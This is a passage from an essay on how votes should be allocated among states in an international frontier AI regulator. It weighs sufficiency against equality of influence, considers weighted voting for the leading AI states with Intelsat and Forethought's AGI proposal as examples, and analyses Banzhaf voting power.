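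Bengtson and Nielsen then compare two cases where the two principles seem to differ. In None, no one has a vote, and in All, everyone has one. Political Equality implies that the two are equally good, since everyone has an equal say in both, while Political Sufficiency implies that All is better, because no one in None has enough of a say. An egalitarian can reply that people should have a say and that their shares should be equal. Bengtson and Nielsen ask why it should then matter to an egalitarian that anyone has a say at all, and they suspect that the answer will be a claim about having enough.

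In Random+, everyone has one vote except a citizen called Random, who has two. In Random–, everyone has two votes except Random, who has one. The inequality is comparable, but Random– seems worse, apparently because Random may have too little say, while it isn't clear that anyone has too little in Random+. An egalitarian could instead explain this by counting the people who are better off than the worst-off, which is one person in Random+ and everyone but Random in Random–. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that this method would rank Random+ level with a dictatorship, where only the dictator, who holds the only vote, is better off than the worst-off.

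Their last argument is that sufficiency is simpler because it explains in the same way why people need food and why they need votes. Egalitarians have to explain why people should have equal votes when they need not have equal amounts of food.

### When enough means equal

The positional argument undermines the hope that sufficiency could be a compromise between equal and weighted votes. If every inequality of influence leaves some state with too little, all states can have enough only if they have equal influence. A sufficiency requirement would then forbid extra influence for the United States and China, just as equality does.

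However, Bengtson and Nielsen can't consistently hold the premise in that strict form. If every inequality left someone with too little influence, Random+ would leave 4,999,999 people with too little and Random– only one, so by a simple count Random+ would be worse. They judge Random– to be worse, which makes sense only if a small inequality can leave everyone with enough. Near the end of the paper they ask only for an "at least roughly" equal distribution of influence. Blau says explicitly that inequality in a positional good sometimes causes insufficiency and sometimes doesn't. For example, if only a handful of aristocrats get a second vote, the commoners can still outvote them every time.

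The cake example also depends on the voting rule. A decides everything because a majority of votes is enough. If both people had to agree, B could reject any division even with 1 per cent of the votes. The power to stop a decision is less positional than the power to pass one. States that want different things compete for the same majority, so when one side gains influence, the other loses it. But a state that can stop the release of a model that endangers its hospitals keeps that protection when other states get the same power. The drawback is that the body will pass fewer decisions. A right to information is even less positional, since a risk assessment is just as useful to Kenya after Chile has read it.

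The gap between enough influence and equal influence therefore depends on what the states are deciding. When states compete for shares of revenue or computing power, each may need nearly equal influence to have enough. A state that mainly wants to learn about dangerous systems and stop them could have enough with much less than an equal share of the votes.

### From citizens to states

Blau's argument and the Conditional Argument are about citizens, but Ypi's doctoral thesis, *Statist Cosmopolitanism* (2008), applies the idea of a positional good to states. Ypi begins with the widely shared view that every person should have enough for a minimally decent life. People depend on their states to secure this, and states compete and bargain over trade and many other things. A weak state gets poor terms even if it receives generous aid, so its people remain at risk. Ypi writes that when power is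 the good, "'enough' is not enough without it being equal", and concludes that guaranteeing enough to every person requires equal power among states.

One of Ypi's examples is Sicily, where the police can fine drivers but can't stop the Mafia from collecting money from shopkeepers. The state has too little power there as long as the Mafia has more. Her main evidence comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), where powerful states offer some developing countries benefits that they refuse to others, threaten vulnerable governments, and send delegations to meetings that poor states can't afford to attend. She says that when the WTO's members formally recognised that developing countries needed special treatment, the only practical result was that those countries got more time to implement the rules.

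WTO members already have one vote each, so these examples don't show that equal votes are enough. Ypi wants states to have equal military and economic power, which no AI regulator could provide. Bengtson and Nielsen similarly concede that, for citizens, having enough of a say includes informal influence, which may require a roughly equal distribution of money. Ypi discusses neither voting rules nor AI, so applying any of these arguments to votes in a frontier AI body is an inference. States are also few, vote in blocs, have unequal populations and can leave, all of which affect the inference.

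#### Few voters

One way to compare the influence of votes is to assume that everyone else decides by tossing a coin, and calculate how often a single voter changes the result under simple majority. In an electorate of five million, a citizen with one vote changes the result about once in 2,800 elections. In a body of 193 states, a state with one vote changes it about once in 17 votes. A second vote roughly doubles the chance in both cases, but the citizen's chance is still tiny, while the state's rises from about 6 to 11 per cent.

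The extra vote gives one state about twice the influence of any other, but the other 192 lose very little. Each one's chance of casting the deciding vote falls from 5.75 to 5.69 per cent. Egalitarians have a clear complaint, but it is hard to see how any of the 192 has fallen below a reasonable minimum. Among states, then, sufficiency can permit an extra vote that equality forbids. This is a problem for the Conditional Argument, according to which an extra vote that violates equality must also leave the others with too little influence.

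Larger weights reduce small states' influence more. If the United States and China had 50 votes each and the other 191 states had one each, a small state would change the result of about one decision in 35, almost always when the two large states disagreed. The United States would change the result of half of all decisions.

When Random– is applied to states, the influence of the state with one vote depends on whether the number of other states is odd or even. In an electorate of five million, the 4,999,999 people with two votes can't split evenly, so one side always leads by at least two votes and Random's single vote never changes the outcome. But in a body of 193, the 192 states with two votes can split 96 to 96, and the state with one vote then decides. If everyone votes, that state has the same voting power as each of the others. If one more state joins with two votes, the state with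 one vote has no voting power. A guaranteed minimum number of votes may therefore give a state no influence. Even where voting power is equal, the state could take its single vote as a sign of lower status, as Bengtson and Nielsen say of citizens with one vote where others have two.

One objection to sufficiency also hardly applies to a body of states, because there are only about 200 states to admit. The objection is that if a democracy keeps adding citizens, each person's vote eventually has almost no effect, so perhaps nobody has enough of a say. Bengtson and Nielsen accept that this may limit how large a democracy can reasonably be. A body of states can also hear from every member. Blau calculates that giving each of ten million citizens 50 minutes would take 950 years. Giving 193 states the same time each would take 161 hours, or about 20 working days, which is feasible for a revision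 of compute limits but not for an emergency halt.

#### Blocs

The same states often vote together for years, so their votes aren't random. Bengtson and Nielsen consider an electorate of five million in which a citizen called Little, the only member of a persistent minority, gets a second vote. They suspect that Little still lacks enough influence, because the others outvote Little as consistently as before.

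In a small body, extra votes can help a persistent minority, but they can also give it control. Suppose four of ten members always lose to the other six. If the four had two votes each, they would win every time by eight to six, and the six would become the persistent minority. It would be fairer to let the four block decisions that seriously harm them without letting them pass whatever they like.

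#### Unequal populations

Differences in population weaken the case for giving states equal influence more than the case for giving each state sufficient influence. Bengtson and Nielsen start from the equal moral worth of persons. It is hard to argue from that premise that Nauru should have the same say as India, but much easier to argue that Nauru's people need some protection.

The threshold for enough influence need not be the same for every state. Blau allows for a minimum of 5 units of a resource for a child and 10 for an adult, because people differ in what they can do with the same amount. India may need more votes than Nauru to have enough influence, while Nauru may need more help using its votes, such as technical advisers its government can't afford.

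A government doesn't always use its influence for its people, though. Ypi considers the objection that equal power for states would strengthen dictatorships. She replies that other principles, such as human rights conventions, should deal with abuses, just as countries don't abolish redistribution because some recipients may commit crimes. Her reply is weaker as a defence of votes in a regulator, because a dictatorship's vote could help block inspections that would protect its own people, and a human rights convention wouldn't prevent that.

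#### States can leave

Citizens usually have to obey the law whether or not they voted for it, which is a large part of their claim to a say in making it. A state can refuse to join a regulator or withdraw from it, so its claim on this ground is weaker.

A state can leave an international body, but it can't escape the effects of other states' decisions. Criminals could use a foreign model to attack Kenya's hospitals whether or not Kenya was a member. If the United States left, it could put its data centres beyond the inspectors' reach. The option of leaving therefore gives far more bargaining power to states that host developers than to other states. This strengthens the case for guaranteeing affected states some influence, although it bases the guarantee on the harm they face rather than on a duty to obey the body's rules.

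The comparison of None and All also changes if states can stay out. Citizens without votes still live under rules that others have made, but if no state has a vote, there may be no common regulator, and each government makes its own AI rules as before. Some governments would prefer that to one vote among 193. The argument for All applies more directly to a commission of experts that could license training runs without giving any state a say. It also has some force today, because most affected states have almost no say over what foreign companies train.

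### Extra votes and ineffective votes

A sufficiency requirement lets the leading AI states have extra voting weight as long as every affected state keeps enough influence. Equal voting rules this out, even where the weaker states would benefit. Suppose the United States would open its data centres to inspectors only in return for extra votes. Kenya might be safer in a body with unequal votes and American inspections than in one with equal votes and no American member. Egalitarians could accept this with regret, just as Blau expects many of them to prefer giving one person 50 minutes and another 60 to giving each two minutes. Someone who held the negative thesis would not regret it if Kenya still had enough influence.

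Many governments would find it insulting to be told that they are entitled only to enough influence. Bengtson and Nielsen imagine a group, the Greens, who have just won equal votes after decades of exclusion. A Green citizen celebrates this as proof that everyone is entitled to an equal say. A member of the majority replies that people like her are entitled only to enough, and that equal votes happen to be the only way to provide it. Bengtson and Nielsen answer that the majority is also entitled only to enough, and that the Greens' history may explain why the remark offends. If the Greens have a claim to compensation, that claim could justify more than an equal say. This answer works less well for former colonies in a body with weighted votes, where they would have just enough influence and the United States would have more.

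Sufficiency also requires more than equal votes, because states in a persistent minority can each have one vote and still never affect a decision. The body would owe these states a remedy, such as the power to block some decisions together or have them reviewed. A state with an equal vote in the assembly but no seat on a powerful council could also object that it has too little influence.

Weaker states would need an agreed standard for what counts as enough influence before they could claim a remedy for having too little. If the charter guaranteed enough influence without defining it, the states with the most votes would probably decide what it meant.

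## The case for giving the leading AI states more weight

In a body with unequal votes, the United States and China would probably have the most, because they host nearly all the leading developers. There is a serious case for this, much of it based on the interests of the states that would have fewer votes, though their governments may see the arrangement as giving in to power.

An international body that regulates the training of frontier AI needs access to a small number of companies and buildings. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten very large companies. He also found that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear technology. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in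 making AI chips have only one to three. Inspectors can't enter a data centre in Texas unless the United States allows it, no matter how many other states have voted for the inspection.

The leading AI states would also have to enforce the rules. In Belfield's proposal, the main incentive to comply is access to the most advanced chips, which states could import only if they complied with an international agency's safeguards. The whole membership could vote to cut off a state that broke the rules, but only the states that control the chip supply could carry out that decision.

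Critics of equal votes also point out that regulation would cost the leading AI states far more than it would cost a country like Nauru. A government that bears none of the cost of a limit may vote for it too easily. The same reasoning also counts against giving the leading states more weight, since a government whose companies profit from a training run may care too little about the harm to everyone else.

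Finally, the leading states can act without the body. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, asks why a country would defer to an international agency when it and a few allies can set standards and export controls themselves. Extra votes might persuade such a country to defer, even if a vote equal to Nauru's would not.

### Four criteria for weights

A charter would need a formula for the extra votes. The formula could allocate them by contribution, capability, population or exposure to harm, and the choice matters a great deal to China, India and small states.

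| Criterion | Reason for using it | Likely order of four states |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | States that pay for the body should control it | United States, China, India, Nauru, if dues follow the UN's scale |
| Capability | States that can build or stop frontier AI have to carry out the decisions | United States, China, India, Nauru |
| Population | Every person should count equally | India, China, United States, Nauru |
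| Exposure to harm, in total | States with the most people at risk have the most at stake | Probably India, China, United States, Nauru |
| Exposure to harm, per person | The most vulnerable people need the most protection | Unclear, but Nauru could come first |

How states rank by contribution depends on what the treaty requires each to pay. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, China about 20 per cent, India about 1 per cent and Nauru 0.001 per cent. But at ITER, according to Forethought, the United States, China and India contribute equally and so have equal votes. If votes follow contributions, negotiators who agree on dues therefore settle most of the argument about votes.

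How states rank on capability depends just as much on how it is defined. If capability means the ability to train frontier models, the United States and China lead. If it includes the ability to make chips, Taiwan and the Netherlands would rank far above India, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, are currently irreplaceable.

The last two rows of the table, on exposure to harm, are rough judgements. If harm falls on people fairly evenly, the ranking follows population. But a cyberattack that shut down Nauru's only hospital would affect the whole country, while the same attack on one hospital in India would affect a tiny fraction of its people. Americans may also be more exposed than most because they use AI more.

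The United States gets the most votes only if votes are weighted by contribution or capability. Weighting by population puts it third, with less than a quarter of India's votes. Anyone who wants to give the leading AI states more weight therefore has to defend one of those two criteria, not just the general idea that votes should reflect differences between states.

### Forethought's proposal for an AGI project

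Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives an example of how votes might be strongly weighted. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can, and more cheaply. The note is tentative, and by its own account its specifics are almost certainly wrong.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries that share intelligence as the Five Eyes: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could buy in later.

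Votes follow equity, which the proposal divides as follows:

| Who holds the equity | Share | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Not clearly stated for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

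Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values and rules to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders have 67 per cent of the equity, just enough for two-thirds of the votes if they all agree. The United States would also need at least five other founders to agree, so any four of the others could block a major decision.

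The two-thirds threshold is less protective than it looks. If companies bought all 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. If the threshold then applied only to those votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could meet it alone. The only remaining check would be the founders' agreement, which the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits.

The founders might get better protection from hardware. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could use kill switches to shut them down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI.

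Non-members that agree to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10 per cent. The project would shut all other non-members out of AI-related trade.

If all 193 UN members shared the 10 per cent, India would get about 0.9 per cent of the equity and Nauru about 0.026 per cent. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so even India wouldn't get one without buying more. Non-members would receive income from the project but have almost no influence over it. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

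#### A project is not a regulator

This proposal is for a project that develops AI, and the argument that votes should depend on financial contributions is much weaker for a regulator. The project's members would invest money, own the results and share the profits, so it is natural for them to vote in proportion to equity, as shareholders do. A regulator has no equity to distribute and needs far less money. Curl estimates that an international body enforcing AI standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year, while Forethought expects a single training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Even if the United States paid 52 per cent of the regulator's budget, it would contribute at most $260 million a year, which a group of other countries could afford to replace.

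American control would also have different consequences in a regulator than in a joint project, where the largest owner would control its own investment. If a regulator gave states the same votes and decided by simple majority, the United States could license American training runs and refuse Chinese ones, and China would have no reason to accept that arrangement.

The reasoning about feasibility does apply to a regulator, which also has to be better for the United States than acting alone. A regulator can likewise require votes from other states in addition to its largest member's. Part of the proposal is already regulation, because members would ban frontier training outside the project and non-members would have to stop theirs to stay in good standing, even though most of the states bound by that rule would have no say in it.

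### Intelsat

Forethought borrowed much of the design from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States chose to share control of a system that it had the technology and money to build alone. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that reached developing countries. The likely alternative was a monopoly by the American telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries. The United States also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. It kept developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one nation, one vote.

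The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the founding terms of 1964. Each member's quota set its share of the costs and votes. The quotas were meant to reflect use of the system, but it had no satellites yet, so the negotiators relied on estimates of telephone traffic. The United States had a quota of 61.0 per cent (Forethought gives 60.1), the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05. A member needed 1.5 per cent, alone or together with others, for a seat on the governing committee.

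The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, and the United States had a majority by itself. But on fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the supporters of a proposal needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which meant 73.5 votes in total.

The other members had only 39 votes, so they could not pass anything on these matters without the United States. But the United States also needed some of their votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, at least four fewer than it needed, so some European members had to agree. The Europeans had 30.5 votes and could block a proposal if they stayed united.

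They couldn't block it forever, because if the committee had not decided after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 votes for some of the fourteen matters, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan. New members could hold no more than 17 per cent of the votes in total, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion to make room for them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent.

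#### How control changed

The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) took effect in February 1973 and based votes on the new Board of Governors on use of the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally.

If the governors couldn't agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either four or more governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight. The agreement left the United States with 40 per cent of the votes, so it lost its majority and could no longer pass anything by itself. It also lost its veto, because it could stop the others from reaching two-thirds but needed three more governors on its side to block a decision altogether.

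Small members gained as well. About 20 governors had seats because of how much their members had invested. Up to five more could represent groups of at least five small members from the same region, however little they had invested. Every state also had one vote in an Assembly, which decided on treaty amendments and gave its views on general policy. The Board kept control of budgets, contracts and the satellites.

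The United States accepted all this because it had promised in 1964 to negotiate a permanent agreement that gave every party a say in general policy. According to Forethought, it made that promise to get a quick deal on favourable terms, and all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. The members had hoped to have the permanent agreement in force by January 1970, but it came three years late, and the interim rules kept the United States in control until then.

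### Votes for the states that create the risk

If a frontier AI body weighted votes by the computing power in each country, a state could gain more say over limits on training by building more data centres, and a state that accepted a strict limit could lose votes to one that didn't. The states with the most to gain from a loose limit would also have the most votes on it. Intelsat's votes had no comparable problem, because its members wanted more use of the satellites.

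A state's AI capability is a better reason to raise its dues than to give it more votes. Curl points to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, which sets dues by the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet. An AI body could similarly set higher dues for the states with the most computing power. Curl suggests that it could separate dues from votes to give developing countries more representation. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, separates the two by giving each member one vote regardless of how much it pays.

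This wouldn't entirely remove the influence of money. More than 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, which donors can withdraw at any time, and critics say this makes it too eager to please its donors. Curl therefore recommends that an AI body be able to perform its core functions without any voluntary contributions. Otherwise a large donor could have a great deal of influence even with an equal vote.

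#### Locking in an early lead

Weights that reflect today's capabilities could also stay in place after those capabilities change. American control of Intelsat declined because the United States expected its lead to shrink and had agreed to renegotiate. In frontier AI, the leading country's advantage might grow instead, if it can use its AI to speed up its research. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance is growing.

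Forethought's proposal calls for a permanent agreement within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years could be far too long, because AGI could by definition do the work of the foreign researchers whose talent is now one reason for the United States to cooperate, so the other members would have less to bargain with. The United States could also use its 52 per cent of the votes to block any amendment that needed a two-thirds majority, much as it can block changes to members' quotas at the IMF.

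A charter could reduce this risk by giving the extra votes an expiry date. If the members failed to agree on new weights by then, the leading states would drop to a lower share. Delay would then hurt the states with the most votes, whereas at Intelsat it helped them.

The lead could shrink instead. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge data centres. The leading states would then be less necessary for enforcement, but they could keep the votes they got when they were indispensable.

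#### "A body without them regulates nothing"

Defenders of extra weight can accept these objections and reply that a body without the United States and China would regulate nothing. This is close to true of training, because nearly every frontier training run would continue even if all the other states voted for a compute limit. It is less true of deployment, because members could still keep unsafe models out of their own markets.

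The leading states have to take part, but that doesn't establish how many votes they should have. A government that fears a ruinous decision needs the power to block it, which it can have without the power to impose decisions on others. Being needed also doesn't show that a state deserves more votes. By the same reasoning, the Netherlands could demand extra votes because nobody can replace ASML. Other states have a practical reason to offer the leading states what it takes to get them to join, but no reason to offer more.

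Nobody knows how much weight the leading AI states would require. The 52 per cent in Forethought's proposal rests on a judgement about what the United States would accept. In 1964 the United States agreed that important decisions about a shared satellite system would need 12.5 votes beyond its own, even though it could have built the satellites alone. Its Cold War reasons for agreeing may not apply to AI, but it depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites. If a regulator also needed China, giving either country a majority would give the other a strong reason to stay out.

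Extra weight for the leading states could also make other states less cooperative. Forethought's survey of voting rules lists two weaknesses of weighted voting: lower compliance and a higher risk that powerful members exploit the others. The survey is rough and draws partly on conversations with language models, so this is weak evidence. But the concern is reasonable, because smugglers can move chips through small states, and a regulator would need those states' customs officers to stop them.

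### Which weights leave room for a floor

Some ways of favouring the leading states are compatible with guaranteed influence for the others, while some make any guarantee worthless.

| Version | Compatible with a floor? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Votes depend on capability alone | No | A state without AI developers or chips has almost no votes |
| One state has a majority, and a simple majority decides | No | The others can never change the result, however many votes the charter guarantees them |
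| One state has a majority but needs a margin of other votes, as at Intelsat in 1964 | Partly | The others can block decisions together, but the largest state can choose its allies and ignore the rest |
| Large states have more votes up to a cap below half, and small states have reserved seats, as at Intelsat from 1973 | Yes | No state decides alone, and small states have some part in every decision |
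| The leading states each have a veto | Sometimes | It depends on what happens when the body can't decide |

In the earlier example where the United States and China had 50 votes each, a small state still changed the result of about one decision in 35. If the United States had 52 per cent of the votes, a small state would never change the result of a simple majority vote. Other states therefore have more influence when two rivals both get extra weight than when one of them holds a majority, at least while the rivals disagree.

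The effect of a veto depends on what the charter allows by default. If developers could train whatever they liked unless the body forbade it, the United States could veto any limit. A small state would gain nothing from the power to block decisions, because the harm would come from the body's failure to act. If every large training run needed a licence, a failure to decide would mean no training, so affected states that together had enough votes to block a licence could protect themselves.

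The leading states would be much less happy with the second arrangement, since a veto can't get a licence approved. They would want enough votes to pass licences, or a guarantee that the others couldn't refuse one without good reason. The United States made a similar demand of Europe in 1964. Intelsat needed some European votes to reach the margin required to approve a budget or a launch, but the United States also got a rule that made those votes unnecessary for many of these decisions after 60 days.

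## Does an equal vote give equal influence, or enough?

In a body of 193 states with one vote each, a state changes the result about once in 17 votes if the others vote by coin toss. This is the state's Banzhaf voting power, the share of possible combinations of the other members' votes in which its own vote changes the result. The American jurist John Banzhaf introduced the measure in 1965. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) traces the idea to Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist who worked it out in 1946.

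A state's voting power is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes by the other members in which the proposal would pass if the state voted yes and fail if it voted no. In a body of three that decides by simple majority, the other two members can vote in four ways, and the third member's vote decides the outcome in the two cases where they disagree. Its voting power is therefore 2 out of 4.

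### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

A state can have a vote and still have no voting power. When the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, began in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers. Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on such a proposal, because the other states' votes in favor always added up to an even number, so they had either at least 12 without Luxembourg or at most 11 with it.

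A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg could change the result only if the others had cast exactly 11 in favour. That could never happen, because each of the others had an even number of votes. France's vote changed the result in 10 of the 32 possible combinations of the other members' votes, Belgium's in 6 and Luxembourg's in none. Yet Luxembourg's guarantee looks generous, since it had almost 6 per cent of the votes for about 0.2 per cent of the population.

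*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that Luxembourg had some voting power before the rule changed in 1973, although textbooks often say it had none. Its vote never mattered in decisions on Commission proposals. When the Council acted without a proposal, however, the required 12 votes had to come from at least four states. France, West Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth state. This was the only one of the 32 possible combinations of the other five states' votes in which Luxembourg's vote mattered.

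Luxembourg also had close allies in Belgium and the Netherlands, with which it formed the Benelux Union. The 2018 paper calculates each country's voting power if the three had settled their position by majority and then cast their five votes together. Any three of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux bloc could then reach 12 votes. Luxembourg's voting power rises from zero to 6 out of 32, the same as Belgium's, and Belgium and the Netherlands lose none. The paper infers from the countries' close cooperation that they probably did act together, but doesn't test this against voting records.

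From 1981 Luxembourg had two votes while Denmark and Ireland had three each, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that all three had the same voting power. Luxembourg even gained power three times when new members joined, mostly because the negotiators had blundered over the weights. If a charter guarantees a minimum number of votes, voting power therefore needs to be recalculated whenever a state joins or the threshold changes.

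### An agency of five states

Suppose five states set up an agency to license frontier training runs. State A has 40 votes, B has 30, and C, D and E have 10 each.

The four states other than C can vote in 16 ways: none votes yes, one does (A, B, D or E), two do (AB, AD, AE, BD, BE or DE), three do (ABD, ABE, ADE or BDE), or all four do. C's voting power is the number of these combinations in which its vote decides whether the licence passes.

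The table lists the decisive combinations for A, B and C under four voting rules. "AD" means that A and D vote yes and the remaining two vote no. D and E have the same figures as C.

| Rule for granting a licence | A's vote decides | B's vote decides | C's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, any three states | 6 of 16: BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE | 6 of 16: AC, AD, AE, CD, CE, DE | 6 of 16: AB, AD, AE, BD, BE, DE |
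| Weighted votes, at least 51 | 11 of 16: B, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE, BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE | 5 of 16: A, AC, AD, AE, CDE | 3 of 16: AD, AE, BDE |
| At least 51 weighted votes from at least three states | 10 of 16: BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE, BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE | 4 of 16: AC, AD, AE, CDE | 4 of 16: AB, AD, AE, BDE |
| At least three states, including A and B | 7 of 16: BC, BD, BE, BCD, BCE, BDE, BCDE | 7 of 16: AC, AD, AE, ACD, ACE, ADE, ACDE | 1 of 16: AB |

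Under the second rule, for example, A and D together have 50 votes, which is too few to approve the licence, but adding C's 10 is enough. A and B together have 70 votes and don't need C.

Weighted voting halves C's power, from 6 to 3. It also slightly lowers B's, although B has 30 per cent of the votes. B has three-quarters as many votes as A but less than half as much power, because A can win with any two of the small states, while B needs either A or all three small states.

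If three states must also agree, C's power rises to 4 and B's falls to 4, so B's 20 extra votes no longer give it more power than C. A can win with any two of the others, and the others can win without A only if all four agree, so it makes no difference whether a supporter is B or C. A government negotiating for extra votes could easily miss this.

C's position is worst when both A and B must agree. Its vote then matters only if A and B both want the licence and D and E both refuse it.

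#### Stopping a licence and passing one

The Banzhaf measure combines the power to stop a decision with the power to pass one. The American sociologist James Coleman separated the two in 1971, and Felsenthal and Machover consider the distinction a useful refinement. An affected state that fears a reckless licence cares mainly about the power to stop it.

With one vote each, the five states can vote in 16 ways that pass a licence, and C could stop 6 of them by switching to no. With weighted votes alone, C could stop 3 of 13, and with the added three-state requirement, it could stop 4 of 12. If A and B must both agree, C could stop only 1 of 7, while A and B could each stop all 7, so each would have a veto.

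The three-state requirement therefore gives C almost as much power to stop licences as an equal vote would. C could stop a licence in 33 per cent of the passing combinations, compared with 38 per cent under equal votes. It would be less able to rescue a licence that was about to fail, and could do so in 4 of 20 failing combinations, compared with 6 of 16 under equal votes.

#### Equal power can be very little power

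Many studies convert the Banzhaf measure into percentages by dividing each member's figure by the total. Felsenthal and Machover warn that these percentages are suitable only for comparing members under the same rule. In a body of three, each member has a third of the power whether the body decides by majority or by unanimity. But a member's vote decides the outcome in half of the possible combinations of the other two members' votes under majority rule, and only a quarter under unanimity.

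The percentages therefore show whether one state has more power than another, but not whether any state has enough. An assembly could give each of 193 states 0.52 per cent of the voting power and still use a rule under which no single state's vote is ever likely to change the result.

### Voting power in the IMF

Researchers have often applied these calculations to the IMF, which usually decides by simple majority but requires 85 per cent for some important matters. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the shares of power of all 191 members of the IMF's Board of Governors at thresholds from 50 to 87 per cent. The members can vote in too many ways to list, so she used an algorithm that counts those ways in groups.

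| Measure | United States | China | Germany | India | Kenya | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.63% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Share of power at a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.43% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| Share of power at an 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% | 0.22% | 0.05% |

Under simple majority, the United States' share of power is about 40 per cent larger than its share of votes, while every other member in the table has a share of power equal to its share of votes or slightly smaller. Petróczy found that power matches votes most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent. At 58 per cent, the United States has 16.93 per cent of the power. She advises negotiators to discuss the threshold along with the weights, because a threshold is usually easier to change.

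This advice is also sound for a frontier AI body, but matching power to votes is only as fair as the allocation of votes. At 58 per cent, Nauru's power would roughly match its small share of the votes, which does not settle whether it has enough power.

At the 85 per cent threshold, the United States can block any decision alone, because the other members together have only 83.51 per cent of the votes, while Germany needs allies. The last row is misleading because it gives the two countries equal figures. These figures assume that members vote at random, in which case very few combinations reach 85 per cent. Those that do usually only just reach it, so losing any large supporter would defeat the proposal. Real governments negotiate until a proposal has wide support, and one that every other member supports will pass without Germany.

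Petróczy also gives an invented example that resembles a body with one leading AI state and many small ones. One member has 20 per cent of the votes, 200 others share the rest equally, and a simple majority decides. The large member has 97.74 per cent of the power, because 200 small states voting by coin toss almost always split close to half and half, so the large member's votes decide the outcome.

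Another common index of voting power, the Shapley–Shubik index, gives the same member only about 25 per cent. It assumes that members join a coalition one by one in random order, and measures how often each member's arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf measure reflects a member's influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index estimates its share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. Decisions about licences are closer to the first case, and decisions about sharing revenue or computing power might be closer to the second. However, Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the idea behind the Shapley–Shubik index is coherent.

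### When the same states always vote together

The Banzhaf measure assumes that each state votes as if by tossing a coin, which governments don't do. In the five-state agency with equal votes, suppose that C, D and E always vote the same way on compute limits because none of them has a frontier developer. Their three votes decide every outcome, so A and B are a persistent minority with no influence over compute limits, even though the Banzhaf measure still gives each of them 6 out of 16.

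The two will sometimes agree with the majority, so they may not look powerless in the voting records. Felsenthal and Machover note that if everyone votes at random, even a member whose vote never matters is on the winning side half the time. Penrose's formula removes this luck. A government that was on the winning side in 80 per cent of votes may simply have wanted what the majority wanted.

Equal voting rights do not protect the persistent minority in a frontier AI body with 193 equal votes, and that minority need not be poor states. On the sharing of benefits, it could well be the few states whose companies own the models. On other questions, it might be a group of small states whose languages or industries the large coalitions ignore.

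#### Forming a bloc

States can also choose to vote together even when their preferences differ. Suppose C, D and E agree to settle their position by majority among themselves and then all vote for it. C's vote now decides the agency's result whenever D and E disagree, which happens in 8 of 16 combinations instead of 6. D and E gain as much, and A and B fall to zero. The average for all five states falls from 6 to 4.8.

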